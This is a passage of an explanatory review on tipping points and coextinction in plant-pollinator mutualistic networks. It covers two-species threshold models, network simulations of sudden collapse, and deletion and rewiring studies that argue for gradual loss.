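# Tipping points and coextinction in mutualistic networks when mutual benefit declines

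## Mutualism, networks and a threshold worked out for two species

Mutualism is an interaction between species that benefits both partners. For example, a bee feeds on nectar and carries pollen from flower to flower, and a bird eats a fruit and drops the seed somewhere new. Hale and Valdovinos (2021), in *Ecological theory of mutualism*, review about ninety years of models of such pairs. They name four main types of mutualism (seed dispersal, pollination, protection and resource exchange) and estimate that about a third of crop production depends on animal pollinators.

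The benefit that partners exchange can shrink, as when nectar becomes thinner, visits become rarer, or fewer of the dispersed seeds take root. When the benefit shrinks slowly, some pairs also decline slowly. Others decline at a moderate pace for a while and then collapse to zero, although the benefit is shrinking no faster than before. A two-species model that needs only a quadratic equation produces both outcomes and shows what determines which one occurs.

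When mutual benefit declines, the outcome depends heavily on how much each species needs the other. An obligate mutualist dies out without its partner, while a facultative one survives alone in smaller numbers. One partnership can contain both kinds. *A 2D Differential Equations Model for Mutualism* (Graves, Peckham and Pastor, 2006) gives the example of *Peltigera* lichens, in which a fungus lives with a nitrogen-fixing cyanobacterium. The fungus is obligate, but the cyanobacterium can usually form colonies of its own. In equations, a facultative species has a positive growth rate when alone, and an obligate species has a negative one because its deaths outnumber its births.

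### Partnerships as a matrix

Few species have only one partner. Ecologists therefore record a community of plants and pollinators as a matrix, with a row for each plant, a column for each pollinator and a mark wherever the two interact. Here is an invented community of four plants and four pollinators:

| | Pollinator A | Pollinator B | Pollinator C | Pollinator D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant 1 | ● | ● | ● | ● |
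| Plant 2 | ● | ● | ● | |
| Plant 3 | ● | ● | | |
| Plant 4 | ● | | | |

The degree of a species is its number of partners, which is the number of marks in its row or column. Plant 1 is a generalist with degree 4, and plant 4 is a specialist with degree 1. Connectance is the share of all possible partnerships that exist. Here it is 10 out of 16, or 0.625.

The staircase shape of the marks shows nestedness, meaning that each specialist's partners are a subset of the generalists' partners. Lever (2020), in *Systemic Risk in Ecosystems*, measures nestedness by taking every pair of plants and every pair of pollinators, dividing the number of partners each pair shares by the smaller of their degrees, and averaging the results. In the matrix above every pair scores 1, so nestedness is 1. If plant 4 depended on pollinator D instead of A, connectance would stay at 0.625, but plant 4 would no longer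 share a partner with plants 2 and 3, and nestedness would fall to 0.71. In a nested network, specialists depend mostly on generalists, which have other partners to rely on.

Real matrices are larger and much emptier. *Dimension reduction of dynamics on modular and heterogeneous directed networks* includes a network from the sub-alpine desert of Tenerife with 11 flowering plants and 38 pollinators, two of them birds and the rest insects. Observers counted a partnership whenever they saw an animal probe a flower for nectar, or eat or collect its pollen. These records show who visits whom but not how much either side gains, which is the quantity that matters when benefits decline.

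### Two partners that cannot live alone

A model of the whole Tenerife network would need 49 equations. Modellers often compress a network of this kind into two, one for an average plant and one for an average pollinator, as in *Network-based restoration strategies maximize ecosystem recovery* and *Rising temperature drives tipping points in mutualistic networks*. The version used here is simpler still, with two identical obligate species whose abundances are x and y:

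dx/dt = x(−a − x + γy/(1 + hγy))

The equation for y is the same with x and y swapped. The expression in brackets is the growth rate per individual, which has three parts.

The first, −a, is the growth rate of the species when it is rare and alone. If a is positive, the species is an obligate mutualist, and it depends more on its partner as a increases.

The second, −x, is crowding. Individuals of the same species compete for space or food, so growth slows as numbers rise. (The units of abundance are such that this term needs no coefficient.)

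The third is the benefit from the partner. When partners are scarce, this benefit is close to γy, so each additional partner adds about γ. This parameter, the mutualistic strength, combines how often the partners meet with how much each meeting helps. When partners are plentiful, the benefit levels off at 1/h, where h is the saturation parameter, because a bee can handle only so many flowers in a day.

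Without saturation, two strongly interacting species can increase each other's numbers without limit. This happens in the first equations for mutualism, which Gause and Witt wrote in 1935 with a benefit proportional to the partner's abundance. Robert May called this a "silly solution", as Hale and Valdovinos recount. Ecologists tried several ways of limiting the benefit. The form used here goes back to a model by Wright, which *Rethinking the logistic approach for population dynamics of mutualistic interactions* (García-Algarra, Galeano and colleagues, 2013) describes along with its predecessors.

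The species are identical, so one can look for states in which x = y. (Unequal starting numbers do not matter near such a state, because the gap between the partners closes by itself.) Apart from x = 0, a population in balance must satisfy

a + x = γx/(1 + hγx)

and multiplying out gives

hγx² − (γ − 1 − ahγ)x + a = 0.

For large γ this quadratic has two positive solutions. The larger is a stable population, to which numbers return after a small disturbance. The smaller is also a balance, but an unstable one, like a ball resting on a hilltop. As γ falls the two solutions approach each other, and they merge when the discriminant is zero, that is, when (γ − 1 − ahγ)² = 4ahγ. Taking the positive square root of both sides and solving for √γ gives √γ = 1/(1 − √(ah)), so the critical value of γ is

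γc = 1/(1 − √(ah))².

Below γc, the only remaining equilibrium is x = 0. The formula applies when ah < 1, meaning that the greatest possible benefit, 1/h, exceeds the rate a at which the species would otherwise decline. If it does not, both species go extinct whatever the value of γ.

Mathematicians call the merger of a stable and an unstable state a saddle-node bifurcation. In *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) treat it as the baseline kind of tipping point. In this kind, a slowly changing condition reaches a value at which the present state stops being stable and the system moves to another. The calculation here assumes that γ changes slowly enough for the populations to keep pace. Hastings and colleagues also describe tipping caused by a change that is too fast, by random fluctuations or by a single large shock.

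The illustrative values a = 0.3 and h = 0.1 give ah = 0.03 and γc = 1.463. The results follow from the equation, not from field data. The last column of the table is for partners that can live alone, a case discussed later.

| Mutualistic strength γ | Obligate pair: stable abundance | Obligate pair: unstable threshold | Facultative pair: stable abundance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.21 | 0.16 | 7.11 |
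| 2 | 4.36 | 0.34 | 5.57 |
| 1.5 | 2.06 | 0.97 | 4.12 |
| 1.463 | 1.43, then 0 | 1.43 | 3.98 |
| 1 | 0 | none | 1.89 |
| 0 | 0 | none | 0.30 |

The obligate pair declines before it collapses. Cutting γ by a third, from 3 to 2, reduces its abundance by 30 percent, and a further cut of a quarter, to 1.5, removes more than half of what remains. Another reduction of 2.5 percent, to about γ = 1.463, then drives the pair extinct from an abundance of 1.43. Extrapolating the earlier decline would suggest that the pair could survive well below this threshold.

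The cause is a feedback loop between the two species. If some outside pressure permanently removes a small number of individuals of one species, its partner receives less benefit, and the partner's equilibrium abundance falls by a fraction g of that loss. This reduces the first species by a further g² of the original loss, and so on. The fraction g is the slope of the benefit curve, γ/(1 + hγx)². At γ = 3, g is 0.37, and a small loss imposed on both species grows to about 1.6 times its original size. The increase is modest because losing a few partners makes little difference when partners are plentiful. At γ = 2, g is 0.57 and the multiplier is 2.3; at γ = 1.5, they are 0.87 and 8. At γc, g reaches 1, so each round of losses is as large as the one before and the total grows without limit.

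The pair falls from an abundance of √(a/h) − a, so the size of the drop depends on how much each species needs the other. When a is 0.03 instead of 0.3, the critical γ is 1.12 and the pair falls from only 0.52. The drop shrinks to zero as a approaches zero.

### The threshold below which a pair dies out

The unstable solution is more than a by-product of the algebra. At γ = 2 it lies at 0.34, while the stable population is 4.36. If a drought or a disease cuts both species to 0.5, they recover. If it cuts them to 0.3, each is too rare to support the other and both die out, with γ unchanged throughout. As γ declines the threshold rises, from 0.16 at γ = 3 to 0.97 at γ = 1.5, so the pair loses its margin from both sides at once. (It also recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which matters for early warning.)

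García-Algarra and colleagues call this point the extinction threshold. When the two species have different abundances, the threshold becomes a curve, which they call the survival watershed. It separates starting abundances that lead to coexistence from those that lead to extinction.

Raising γ does not bring an extinct pair back. When both species are very rare, the benefit term is nearly zero whatever the value of γ, and the growth rate per individual is close to −a. Extinction is therefore stable at every mutualistic strength. Even at γ = 10, the threshold is about 0.035. A manager who restored all the lost benefit would still have to reintroduce both species in numbers above the threshold.

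Immigration changes this only partly. If 0.01 units of each species arrive per unit of time, the pair still collapses at almost the same point, γ = 1.46, but both species then persist at a few hundredths of a unit. When γ rises again, they stay near that level until the low state disappears at about γ = 3.32, more than twice the value at which they collapsed, and their numbers climb to 6.55. This gap between the conditions for collapse and those for recovery is called hysteresis.

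A pair can still be saved just after it passes the tipping point. The table shows the abundance that the pair can sustain, and actual numbers take time to fall to that level. At γ = 1.45, just past the tipping point, a pair at abundance 1.43 shrinks at first by little more than 1 percent per unit of time. If γ returns to 2 before abundance falls below 0.34, the pair survives. Hastings and colleagues make the same point about coral reefs, where quick action could rescue a system that has already tipped.

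Other ways of writing the benefit lead to the same behaviour. Graves and colleagues use an exponential curve for saturation and find, for obligate pairs, a region of survival above a threshold that ends where the stable and unstable states merge. Wang and Wu (2015) start from individuals that compete for sites on a lattice, and again two species that cannot live alone coexist only if the mutualism is strong and their densities are large. Saturation is not even necessary for the threshold. With h = 0 the pair dies out whenever γ is 1 or less; above that it has a threshold at a/(γ − 1), beyond which numbers grow without limit. (Hale and Valdovinos draw this case too, but their original caption swapped strong and weak benefits, an error that *Correction to Ecological theory of mutualism* (2024) puts right.)

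It is less clear how common such pairs are. García-Algarra and colleagues report that they had to tune parameters considerably to find a threshold between extinction and coexistence in Wright's equations. In the symbols used here, their heavily dependent pair has ah = 0.5 and γ = 13.2, not far above its critical γ of 11.7. For identical partners, the formula removes the need to search, since a threshold exists whenever ah is below 1 and γ is above γc. Graves and colleagues suggest that obligate pairs may be rare in nature, because in the example they plot, such pairs coexist over only a tiny part of the possible growth rates.

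### Partners that can live alone

The last column of the table shows abundance when both species have a growth rate of +0.3 alone, instead of −0.3, and everything else is unchanged. Abundance falls from 7.11 at γ = 3 to 5.57 at γ = 2, 4.12 at γ = 1.5 and 1.89 at γ = 1. When the benefit is gone, it reaches 0.3, the level each species can sustain by itself. The decline is steepest around the middle but has no jump. It also has no hysteresis, so if γ rises again, abundance climbs back through the same values.

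The algebra shows why. With a growth rate r in place of −a, the quadratic becomes

hγx² − (γ − 1 + rhγ)x − r = 0.

The product of its two solutions, −r/(hγ), is negative, so exactly one solution is positive. The stable population therefore never has a second equilibrium to merge with. The loop between the partners still amplifies losses, but the fraction g never rises above 0.71. The loop weakens as the partners become rare, because a larger share of each species' growth then comes from its own resources.

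Dependence without a feedback loop does not produce a jump either. Suppose x is again obligate, with a = 0.3, but its partner stays at y = 5 whatever happens to x, as if the partner gained nothing from the relationship. The abundance of x then falls gradually, from 5.70 at γ = 3 to 4.70 at γ = 2 and 3.03 at γ = 1, until the species dies out at γ = 0.06. In this model, an abrupt collapse requires both a feedback loop in which each partner's losses reduce the other and partners that cannot persist without the benefits they exchange.

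Many real partnerships are mixed, with one obligate and one facultative partner. In the simulated networks of *Mutualism supports biodiversity when the direct competition is weak*, for instance, the plants can always live alone, but in some communities the animals cannot. As γ falls, a mixed pair can either lose its obligate species gradually or collapse abruptly. When an obligate species with growth rate −0.3 is paired with a facultative one with +0.3, the obligate species declines gradually to zero at γ = 1.03. If the facultative partner's growth rate is only +0.1, the pair collapses at γ = 1.24, with the obligate species falling from about 0.8 to zero and the facultative one from about 1.0 to 0.1. A few returning individuals of the obligate species can then establish themselves only when γ exceeds 3.09, because the surviving partner has become too scarce to support them. With equal γ and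 h for both species, the jump appears when the obligate species declines alone faster than the facultative one grows alone. This agrees with Hale and Valdovinos, who find thresholds where the obligate partner's growth rate is strongly negative and the facultative partner's is close to zero.

Their review covers many more models than this one, and in nearly all of them thresholds can occur only when at least one partner is obligate. In some strongly nonlinear models, two facultative partners can also have two stable states, one at low and one at high abundance. Sudden shifts are therefore still possible, but the lower state is above zero because each partner can survive without the other. In models that include the costs of mutualism, which the equation here leaves out, one partner can also become so abundant that it exploits the other to extinction.

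Hale and Valdovinos also point out that most species have several possible partners and so are not obligate towards any one of them. Many would probably still die out if they lost all their partners at once. Such a species depends on its partners as a group, and the loop includes every species that shares those partners.

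## The case for sudden, community-wide collapse

When species share partners, each plant and pollinator belongs to many feedback loops, and how these loops overlap determines whether a community loses its species a few at a time or all together. The fullest argument for simultaneous collapse is *The sudden collapse of pollinator communities* (Lever, van Nes and colleagues, 2014), a simulation study that is also the second chapter of Lever's thesis.

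### One equation for each species

Their model extends the two-species equations to any number of plants and pollinators. For plant i, with abundance Pᵢ,

dPᵢ/dt = Pᵢ(rᵢ − Σⱼ CᵢⱼPⱼ + Bᵢ/(1 + hᵢBᵢ)) + μ, where Bᵢ = Σₖ γᵢₖAₖ,

and for pollinator k, with abundance Aₖ,

dAₖ/dt = Aₖ(rₖ − d_A − Σₗ CₖₗAₗ + Bₖ/(1 + hₖBₖ)) + μ, where Bₖ = Σᵢ γₖᵢPᵢ.

As before, r is a species' growth rate when it is rare and alone. The C terms describe competition, which now also occurs among plant species and among pollinator species. Competition is much weaker between species (0.01 to 0.05) than within one (0.8 to 1.1), so no species drives out another by competition alone. B is the total benefit a species gets from all its partners, and saturation applies to this total. A tiny amount of immigration, μ = 0.0001, lets lost species return if conditions allow.

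A species with more partners gets less from each of them. The strength of each partnership is γ₀/k^δ, where k is the species' number of partners and δ, the trade-off exponent, is 0.5 here. A pollinator with four plants therefore gains half as much from each as a pollinator with one, but twice as much in total if the plants are equally common.

The remaining symbol, d_A, is the driver of pollinator decline, meaning any pressure that lowers the growth or raises the mortality of all pollinators, such as insecticides or disease. Raising d_A leaves mutualistic strength unchanged but leads to the same threshold as lowering γ. In the two-species model, the critical γ increases with a, the rate at which a species declines alone, and d_A adds directly to that rate. A community can therefore cross its threshold because the benefit shrinks or because its members need more benefit than they get.

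Every species starts out facultative, with r between 0.05 and 0.35. A pollinator becomes obligate once d_A exceeds its r, while the plants stay facultative throughout. "Collapse" in the results therefore means extinction only for the pollinators. Plant numbers drop suddenly whenever pollinator numbers do, but the plants persist at low abundance in the model because they can live alone.

### Raising the pressure and easing it again

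Lever and colleagues simulated communities of 25 plant and 25 pollinator species. In one set of networks, they placed partnerships at random and varied connectance from 0.1 to 0.35. In the other, they held connectance at 0.15 and varied nestedness from 0.2 to 0.7. To make a network more nested, their algorithm repeatedly moved a partnership from one species to another that already had more partners. It never removed a species' last partner, and it never connected certain pairs, since some species cannot interact. For example, a late-flowering plant cannot feed an insect that flies only in early spring. They tested 250 networks at each level of connectance and nestedness.

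In each network they raised d_A in steps of 0.01, letting the populations settle after each step, until every pollinator's abundance had fallen below 0.01, which they counted as extinction. They then lowered d_A in the same steps to look for hysteresis. They counted a change in a pollinator's abundance as sudden if it exceeded 0.2 within one step.

Most pollinators disappeared suddenly in every kind of network, but the number of species lost at once varied between them. Sparse random networks typically had several partial collapses, each removing a few species, before the last pollinators died out. Nested networks with the same connectance typically had a single collapse that removed all pollinators. Even a small increase in nestedness, from 0.2 to 0.25, made partial collapses much rarer. Adding partnerships to random networks had the same effect, and at the highest connectance partial collapses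 almost vanished. The rare partial collapses in highly nested networks involved a generalist with a large group of specialists that depended on it alone. Such a group could collapse while the rest of the community survived.

Nested and highly connected communities also lasted longer than sparse random ones, losing their last pollinators at a higher d_A. When the pressure eased, their pollinators began to return sooner, also at a higher d_A. But the collapse point had shifted further than the recovery point, so the gap between the two was wider and conditions had to improve more after a collapse before any pollinator returned.

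Recovery tended to resemble collapse in reverse. Among random communities with a connectance of 0.15, 92 percent of those that had collapsed in several steps also recovered in several steps, compared with 21 percent of those that had collapsed in one step. In 79 percent of these random communities, the last species to collapse were among the first to return. The general pattern also held when communities had 35 plants and 35 pollinators, when competition was somewhat stronger, and when every species had at least two partners.

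### Why pollinators that share a plant fall together

Two pollinators that visit the same plant affect each other in opposite ways. They compete directly, but each also helps the other by keeping their shared plant abundant. Lever and colleagues illustrate the balance with three pollinators and two plants. Pollinators 1 and 2 both visit plant 1, and pollinator 3 is the only visitor of plant 2. With every parameter at the middle of the range they used for this example, the equations give these values:

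| Driver d_A | Pollinators 1 and 2: abundance of each | Pollinator 3: abundance | Support through the shared plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.09 | 1.89 | 0.04 |
| 0.40 | 1.33 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 0.50 | 1.26 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 0.72 | 0 | 0 | none |

The last column shows how much support pollinator 1 receives from pollinator 2 through plant 1, measured as the rise in pollinator 1's growth rate per individual when pollinator 2 increases by one unit. Competition between the two lowers the same growth rate by 0.05 at every value of d_A. At first the support is slightly smaller than this loss, so on balance the two species slightly harm each other. As all populations shrink, the benefit curves become steeper and each additional individual adds more benefit. At the moment of collapse the support is 0.28, more than five times the loss from competition. Lever and colleagues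 connect this with the stress-gradient hypothesis, which holds that species help each other more as conditions get harsher.

Pollinator 3 has no such support. It dies out at d_A = 0.46, while pollinators 1 and 2 last until 0.72 and then disappear together from an abundance of 0.43 each. Competition explains much of the difference, because pollinator 3 would have lasted until 0.66 without the other two. Pollinators 1 and 2 last as long as they do because they support each other, but once d_A exceeds 0.58, neither can survive without the other. If a disease removed pollinator 2 at d_A = 0.65, pollinator 1 would follow, even though the two interact directly only by competing. After both have gone, d_A must fall to 0.50 before either can return.

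Connectance and nestedness both increase the number of pollinators that share plants, as pollinators 1 and 2 do. Higher connectance means more partnerships over the same number of plants, so any two pollinators are more likely to share one. Nestedness has the same effect without adding partnerships, because it concentrates them on the same generalist plants. In a highly nested community, almost every pollinator supports almost every other, and each can persist in conditions that would eliminate it alone. When the shared plants can no longer sustain them, they all collapse at the same value of d_A.

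### Endurance in exchange for joint collapse

Overlapping partnerships therefore let a community withstand more pressure, but also make it more likely to fail as a whole. Lever and colleagues point out that pollinators that do the same job also depend on the same plants, so pollination can vanish suddenly even when many species provide it and differ in how well they tolerate the pressure. This runs against a common argument for biodiversity, the insurance hypothesis, which holds that if many species do the same job, some should continue when others are lost.

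The trade-off also appears in models that combine mutualism with competition, which Mariani, Ren and colleagues (2019) review in *Nestedness in complex networks*. More nested networks allow all species to coexist under a wider range of conditions, but nestedness tends to reduce global stability, meaning the absence of a second state into which a community could fall. Whether a nested community seems robust or fragile therefore depends on which of these two properties is measured.

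A real community's exposure to this risk depends partly on how close its species are to saturation. In the final chapter of the thesis, Lever suggests that large collapses are less likely where species are limited by how much food or pollination they can handle than where they are limited by how much is available. The table above shows why. Support between pollinators is weak while plants and pollinators are plentiful, and becomes strong only after abundance has fallen a good deal. Pollinators 1 and 2 have lost more than two thirds of their original numbers by d_A = 0.70, so a substantial decline comes before the sudden collapse, as it does with the obligate pair.

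### Warming and pesticides in recorded networks

Later studies modelled specific pressures on recorded networks, rather than a general driver on invented ones. *Rising temperature drives tipping points in mutualistic networks* covers 139 plant–pollinator networks from around the world. In its simulations, which run from 0 to 40°C, temperature changes the growth rates of all species, the mortality of pollinators and the saturation parameter. In a network of 61 pollinators and 17 plants, warming caused a sudden collapse when the average mutualistic strength γ₀ was between 0.5 and 1. When γ₀ was 1.5 or higher, pollinators declined with warming but did not collapse.

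The same study also held temperature constant and slowly lowered only the mutualistic benefit, γ₀, from 3 to 0. At temperatures up to about 20°C, the pollinators declined smoothly and recovered along the same path. Hysteresis appeared at about 28°C and grew with further warming. At 40°C the community collapsed abruptly at γ₀ = 1.1 and did not recover even when γ₀ returned to 3. This fits the two-species result, because heat lowers growth and raises mortality, and once mortality exceeds growth, pollinators that could live alone in mild conditions become obligate mutualists.

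These simulations support only part of what Lever and colleagues found about network structure. At high temperatures, more nested networks kept all their pollinators until γ₀ fell to a lower value. Nestedness therefore delayed the first extinction, but its effect on the final collapse was mixed.

A range of 0 to 40°C also does little to show which communities will get hot enough to collapse. *Warming demands extensive tropical but minimal temperate management in plant-pollinator networks* (Datta, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) simulated 11 networks using projected monthly temperatures up to 2100 and separate heat tolerances for each region. Under high emissions, pollinators declined by about 50 percent in tropical networks, where species already live near their heat limits, and by about 5 percent in temperate ones. Even the tropical figure is an average, and it falls well short of total collapse.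 Datta and colleagues argue that models that use the same parameters for every region exaggerate the danger in temperate regions and understate it in the tropics.

Pesticides kill pollinators and also weaken the mutualism between them and plants. Chattopadhyay, Samadder and Bhattacharya (2023), in *Pesticide Mediated Critical Transition in Plant-Pollinator Networks*, modelled pollinators that take in poison from the plants they visit. The poison raises their mortality and lowers mutualistic strength in both directions. In four recorded networks that the study examines closely, abundance declined as contamination rose, then collapsed abruptly. It recovered only when contamination fell far below the level that caused the collapse. Across the study's 105 networks, communities with a lower γ tolerated less contamination.

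The collapse is abrupt largely because of the model's assumptions. All plants and pollinators have the same negative growth rate when alone, which makes them obligate, and species within a group do not compete. Two obligate partners always collapse abruptly in the two-species model, so a community made only of such species almost has to do the same. The study is more informative about which networks tolerate the most contamination. Nested networks tolerated more, in agreement with Lever and colleagues, but highly connected ones tolerated less. Chattopadhyay and colleagues explain that a pollinator with more plant partners takes in more poison. Extra connections, which help when partners pass on only benefits, can therefore do harm when they also carry poison. However, the larger networks also had lower connectance and tolerated more, so simple correlations cannot fully separate the effects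 of size and connectance.

One experiment suggests that communities that last longer do not always collapse all at once. It halved the pesticide load of the plant with the most partners and left all other plants unchanged. All 105 networks then survived down to a lower γ, and in some of them a few species died out before the rest, whereas previously all had died out together.

Recovery looks even harder in *Reviving collapsed plant–pollinator networks from a single species*, which simulates 115 recorded networks with a falling γ₀. The networks collapsed at values of 1.5 or below, and 94 percent of them never fully recovered, even when γ₀ rose to 4.85. "Collapse" is defined more loosely here and includes any network with less than 90 percent of its original species. The indirect effects between species were mostly negative in these simulations, and competition hindered recovery, whereas Lever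 and colleagues describe mutual support. The three-pollinator example shows that both can occur in the same kind of model, because support outweighs competition only when it is strong enough, and it is strongest among species that share partners and are close to collapse.

### What the argument takes for granted

Lever and colleagues acknowledge that their model includes only mutualism and competition. They leave to future work how the herbivores, predators and parasites of real plants and pollinators would affect collapse.

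A second concession concerns how they chose their communities. Partial collapses were possible only if species differed substantially in growth, competition and mutualistic strength. Species that are much alike tend to reach their limits at much the same time, so a model with little variation will produce a joint collapse almost automatically. This is a reason to be cautious about the later simulations, which mostly give all species the same basic growth rates. (The warming study did repeat some runs with rates that varied between species, and found that the tipping point hardly moved.)

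Lever and colleagues needed variation in their parameters, but with many random combinations some species could not survive even before the pressure began. They drew new parameters until all 50 species coexisted, and discarded a network after 500 failures, so the results describe communities selected for being intact at the start. Failures were most common at intermediate nestedness, perhaps because some species there already benefited from shared partners while others faced mainly competition. The contrast between random and highly nested networks is therefore firmer than the results for the networks in between.

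Every pollinator in the model also faces the same d_A, although a real insecticide or disease harms some species more than others. Uneven pressure could keep species from collapsing together, as the pesticide experiment with a single plant suggests. It could also make the collapse happen sooner if it fell hardest on the species that support the most others.

Nine years later, two of the original authors, Bascompte and Scheffer (2023), restated the trade-off in *The Resilience of Plant–Pollinator Networks*. They write of the link between nestedness and simultaneous collapse: "We do not know yet how generic this result is." They consider testing such predictions in the field a major challenge, and they ask whether one can make a community more resilient without making an eventual collapse larger.

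Seasonal timing may also affect whether a community collapses suddenly. In the models above, partners that can meet at all can do so throughout the year. Clegg and Gross (2026), in *Temporal Structure Mediates the Robustness and Collapse of Plant–Pollinator Networks*, built a model in which species come and go with the seasons. A pollinator must then find food throughout its active period, and a short gap in flowering can eliminate it even if plants are abundant for the rest of the year. Such bottlenecks made the communities less robust and more prone to secondary extinctions. The seasonal pattern of interactions also determined whether a community changed gradually or collapsed abruptly.

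## The case for gradual loss

Most simulations that show sudden collapse fix which plants each pollinator visits and how it divides its visits among them. Real communities differ in two ways that favour gradual loss. Most species have more partners than they need, and many pollinators switch to other flowers when their usual ones become scarce.

### Spare partners

The classic evidence for redundancy, meaning spare partners, comes from *Tolerance of pollination networks to species extinctions* (Memmott, Waser and Price, 2004). The study used two unusually detailed historical records. Clements and Long recorded 918 partnerships between 97 plant species and 275 pollinator species over 11 years on Pikes Peak, Colorado. Robertson recorded 15,265 partnerships between 456 plant species and 1,428 pollinator species over 22 years near Carlinville, Illinois.

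Memmott and colleagues deleted pollinators from each record and counted a plant as extinct once it had lost its last pollinator. They did this in random order, then with the most specialised pollinators first, then with the most generalised first. Specialists are often rare, so losing them first is the most likely sequence. Losing generalists first is the worst case, but it is conceivable because honeybees and bumblebees are generalists and both have declined.

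When pollinators were deleted in random order, most plant extinctions came only after 70 to 80 percent of the pollinators had gone. When specialists were deleted first, the plants survived even longer. In the Illinois network, almost all of them survived until only the ten most generalised pollinators remained, then went extinct as those ten were deleted. When generalists were deleted first, plants disappeared sooner, but roughly in proportion to the number of pollinators deleted. This is the best support for gradual loss, since even the worst order of deletion caused no sudden drop in the number of plant species.

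A short calculation explains why random losses do so little at first. If a fraction f of all pollinators has gone, a plant with k pollinators has lost every one of them with a probability of about fᵏ:

| Pollinators per plant | 50% of pollinators gone | 70% gone | 80% gone | 90% gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 13% | 34% | 51% | 73% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3% | 11% | 35% |
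| 30 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 4% |

Plants had an average of 9.5 pollinators each in Colorado and 33 in Illinois. The typical plant had fewer, because a few plants with very many pollinators raised the averages. Still, only 18 percent of the Colorado plants and 11 percent of the Illinois plants depended on a single pollinator.

Redundancy alone does not explain why the plants also tolerated the loss of generalists. Memmott and colleagues attribute this to nestedness. Generalist pollinators share many of their plants, so each deletion leaves only a few plants without any visitor. (In the simulations of Lever and colleagues, the same property made pollinators collapse together.)

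The tolerance disappears when plants can also die out from causes other than losing their pollinators. Memmott and colleagues pooled plants and pollinators and deleted the species with the most partners first. The Colorado network then collapsed after losing 21 percent of its species and the Illinois network after losing 22 percent. Many specialists die out when the generalist plant or pollinator they depend on is lost, and spare partners offer little protection when both kinds of generalist are lost at once. In further runs, the risk to plants ranged from a sixtieth to half of the risk to pollinators, and the networks became less tolerant as it rose.

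Memmott and colleagues consider deleting only pollinators more realistic than assuming that plants and pollinators face equal risk, because pollinators are generally in more danger. They concede that including some risk to plants is probably more realistic still. If the benefit that partners exchange is shrinking, both groups weaken at the same time, so it is hard to justify treating one of them as safe.

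### What a list of species leaves out

A more basic limitation is that these studies use a list of which species visit which, without the number of individuals in each species. A plant whose one remaining pollinator is nearly extinct counts as alive, just like a plant with thirty abundant pollinators. When a plant becomes scarcer, its pollinators are unaffected, so the feedback that makes the obligate pair collapse abruptly is missing. Deleting species from the list can't reproduce that collapse, because each partner survives until the other is deleted.

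The results also relate plant losses to the number of pollinators deleted, not to the pressure that eliminates them. Suppose plants disappear in exact proportion to pollinators. If a small rise in pressure eliminates half the pollinators at once, half the plants follow, and the community collapses suddenly even though the graph of plants against pollinators is a straight line. Deletion studies therefore measure the damage done by a given set of losses, but they cannot show whether those losses come one at a time.

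Memmott and colleagues also assumed, for simplicity, that all visitors are equally good pollinators, which makes plants look safer than they are. Their assumption that surviving pollinators never add new plants to their diet has the opposite effect.

### Pollinators that change plants

Ecologists call such a change of partners rewiring. Kaiser-Bunbury, Muff and colleagues (2010) introduced it to deletion studies in *The robustness of pollination networks to the loss of species and interactions*. They divided the records of two networks into 12 consecutive two-week periods and let species that lost a partner switch to other potential partners. The rewired networks were more stable than the fixed ones, especially when species disappeared at random. They also weighted partnerships by strength. But when they deleted the strongest interactors first, the total strength of the plants' partnerships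 fell along an S-shaped curve that was steep in the middle. They warn that disturbances that eliminate these species could cause a sudden collapse.

Maia, Marquitti and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction generalisation and demographic feedbacks drive the resilience of plant-insect networks*, combined rewiring with the population feedback that lists leave out. They deleted plants at random from 26 pollination networks. After each loss, the affected insects could move to a new plant, and were more likely to if they had little food left. They could choose only plants already used by insects with similar diets, and favoured abundant ones. The model then recalculated the abundance of every species. Rewiring raised robustness, a measure of how many species remain as deletions continue, by an average of 27 percent (range 4 to 74 percent). Control networks with the same size and connectance, but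 without the real arrangement of partnerships, gained only 13 percent. Without rewiring, the feedback between plants and pollinators led to longer chains of extinction than in networks of plants and herbivores.

The gain from rewiring depends on how species choose new partners. *Robustness to extinction and plasticity derived from mutualistic bipartite ecological networks* models 130 networks of several types. Rewiring made very little difference when species disappeared at random. When the losses were targeted, switching partners according to affinity for particular resources harmed the network more than switching at random.

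Domínguez-Garcia, Molina and colleagues (2026) measured rewiring in the field in *Plant-Pollinator Interaction Rewiring Boosts Year-to-Year Community Persistence*. They followed 12 sites in south-western Spain for eight years and recorded 290 pollinator species and 1,270 different partnerships. Only about 37 percent of pollinator species and 58 percent of plant species stayed from one year to the next. About 80 percent of new partnerships involved a newly arrived species, and the other 20 percent were rewiring between species present in both years.

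To test whether this rewiring helps, Domínguez-Garcia and colleagues put each year's network into a population model and measured the range of growth rates at which all the pollinators would survive. They compared this range with those of 500 versions of the same network in which the rewired partnerships were shuffled. The real network's range was wider than the shuffled average by more than one standard deviation in about 58 percent of the 84 cases. Random rewiring would be expected to produce this in roughly 16 percent. The advantage was weaker for partnerships with newcomers.

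This is good evidence that real rewiring supports persistence better than random rewiring, but the benefit was calculated, and nobody observed a pollinator survive because it had changed plants. The measure of persistence varied little, from 0.48 to 0.53, and some shuffled networks did better than the real ones. Rewiring was most closely associated with changes in pollinator abundance, so part of it may reflect which pollinators happened to be common that year. The population model has no saturation, and the study did not test how the communities would fail as mutual benefit declined.

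Rewiring also needs suitable partners within reach. *Projecting bumble bee pollination network disassembly* (Catchen et al., 2026) combines bumblebee networks with projections of where species will live as the climate warms. It projects hotspots where up to half of all the partnerships in the system disappear, often faster than new ones form.

### Competition for food and the tipping point

Pollinators can adjust without finding new plants, by spending more time on the better ones among those they already visit. Terpstra, Marquitti and Vasconcelos (2024), in *Adaptive foraging of pollinators fosters gradual tipping under resource competition*, added this behaviour to the model of Lever and colleagues. They kept the terms for growth, competition, saturation and the driver of decline d_A, but rewrote the total benefit Bₖ that pollinator k gets from its plants:

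Bₖ = Σᵢ αᵢₖβᵢₖφᵢ, where φᵢ = Pᵢ/(Σₗ αᵢₗβᵢₗAₗ)^q.

Here αᵢₖ is the share of its effort that pollinator k spends on plant i, so each pollinator's shares add up to 1, and βᵢₖ describes how well the two species suit each other. The food available on plant i, φᵢ, increases with the plant's abundance Pᵢ and decreases with the combined demand of all its visitors. The exponent q sets how strongly visitors reduce one another's food. At q = 0 they have no effect on it, and at q = 1 doubling the demand halves the food available.

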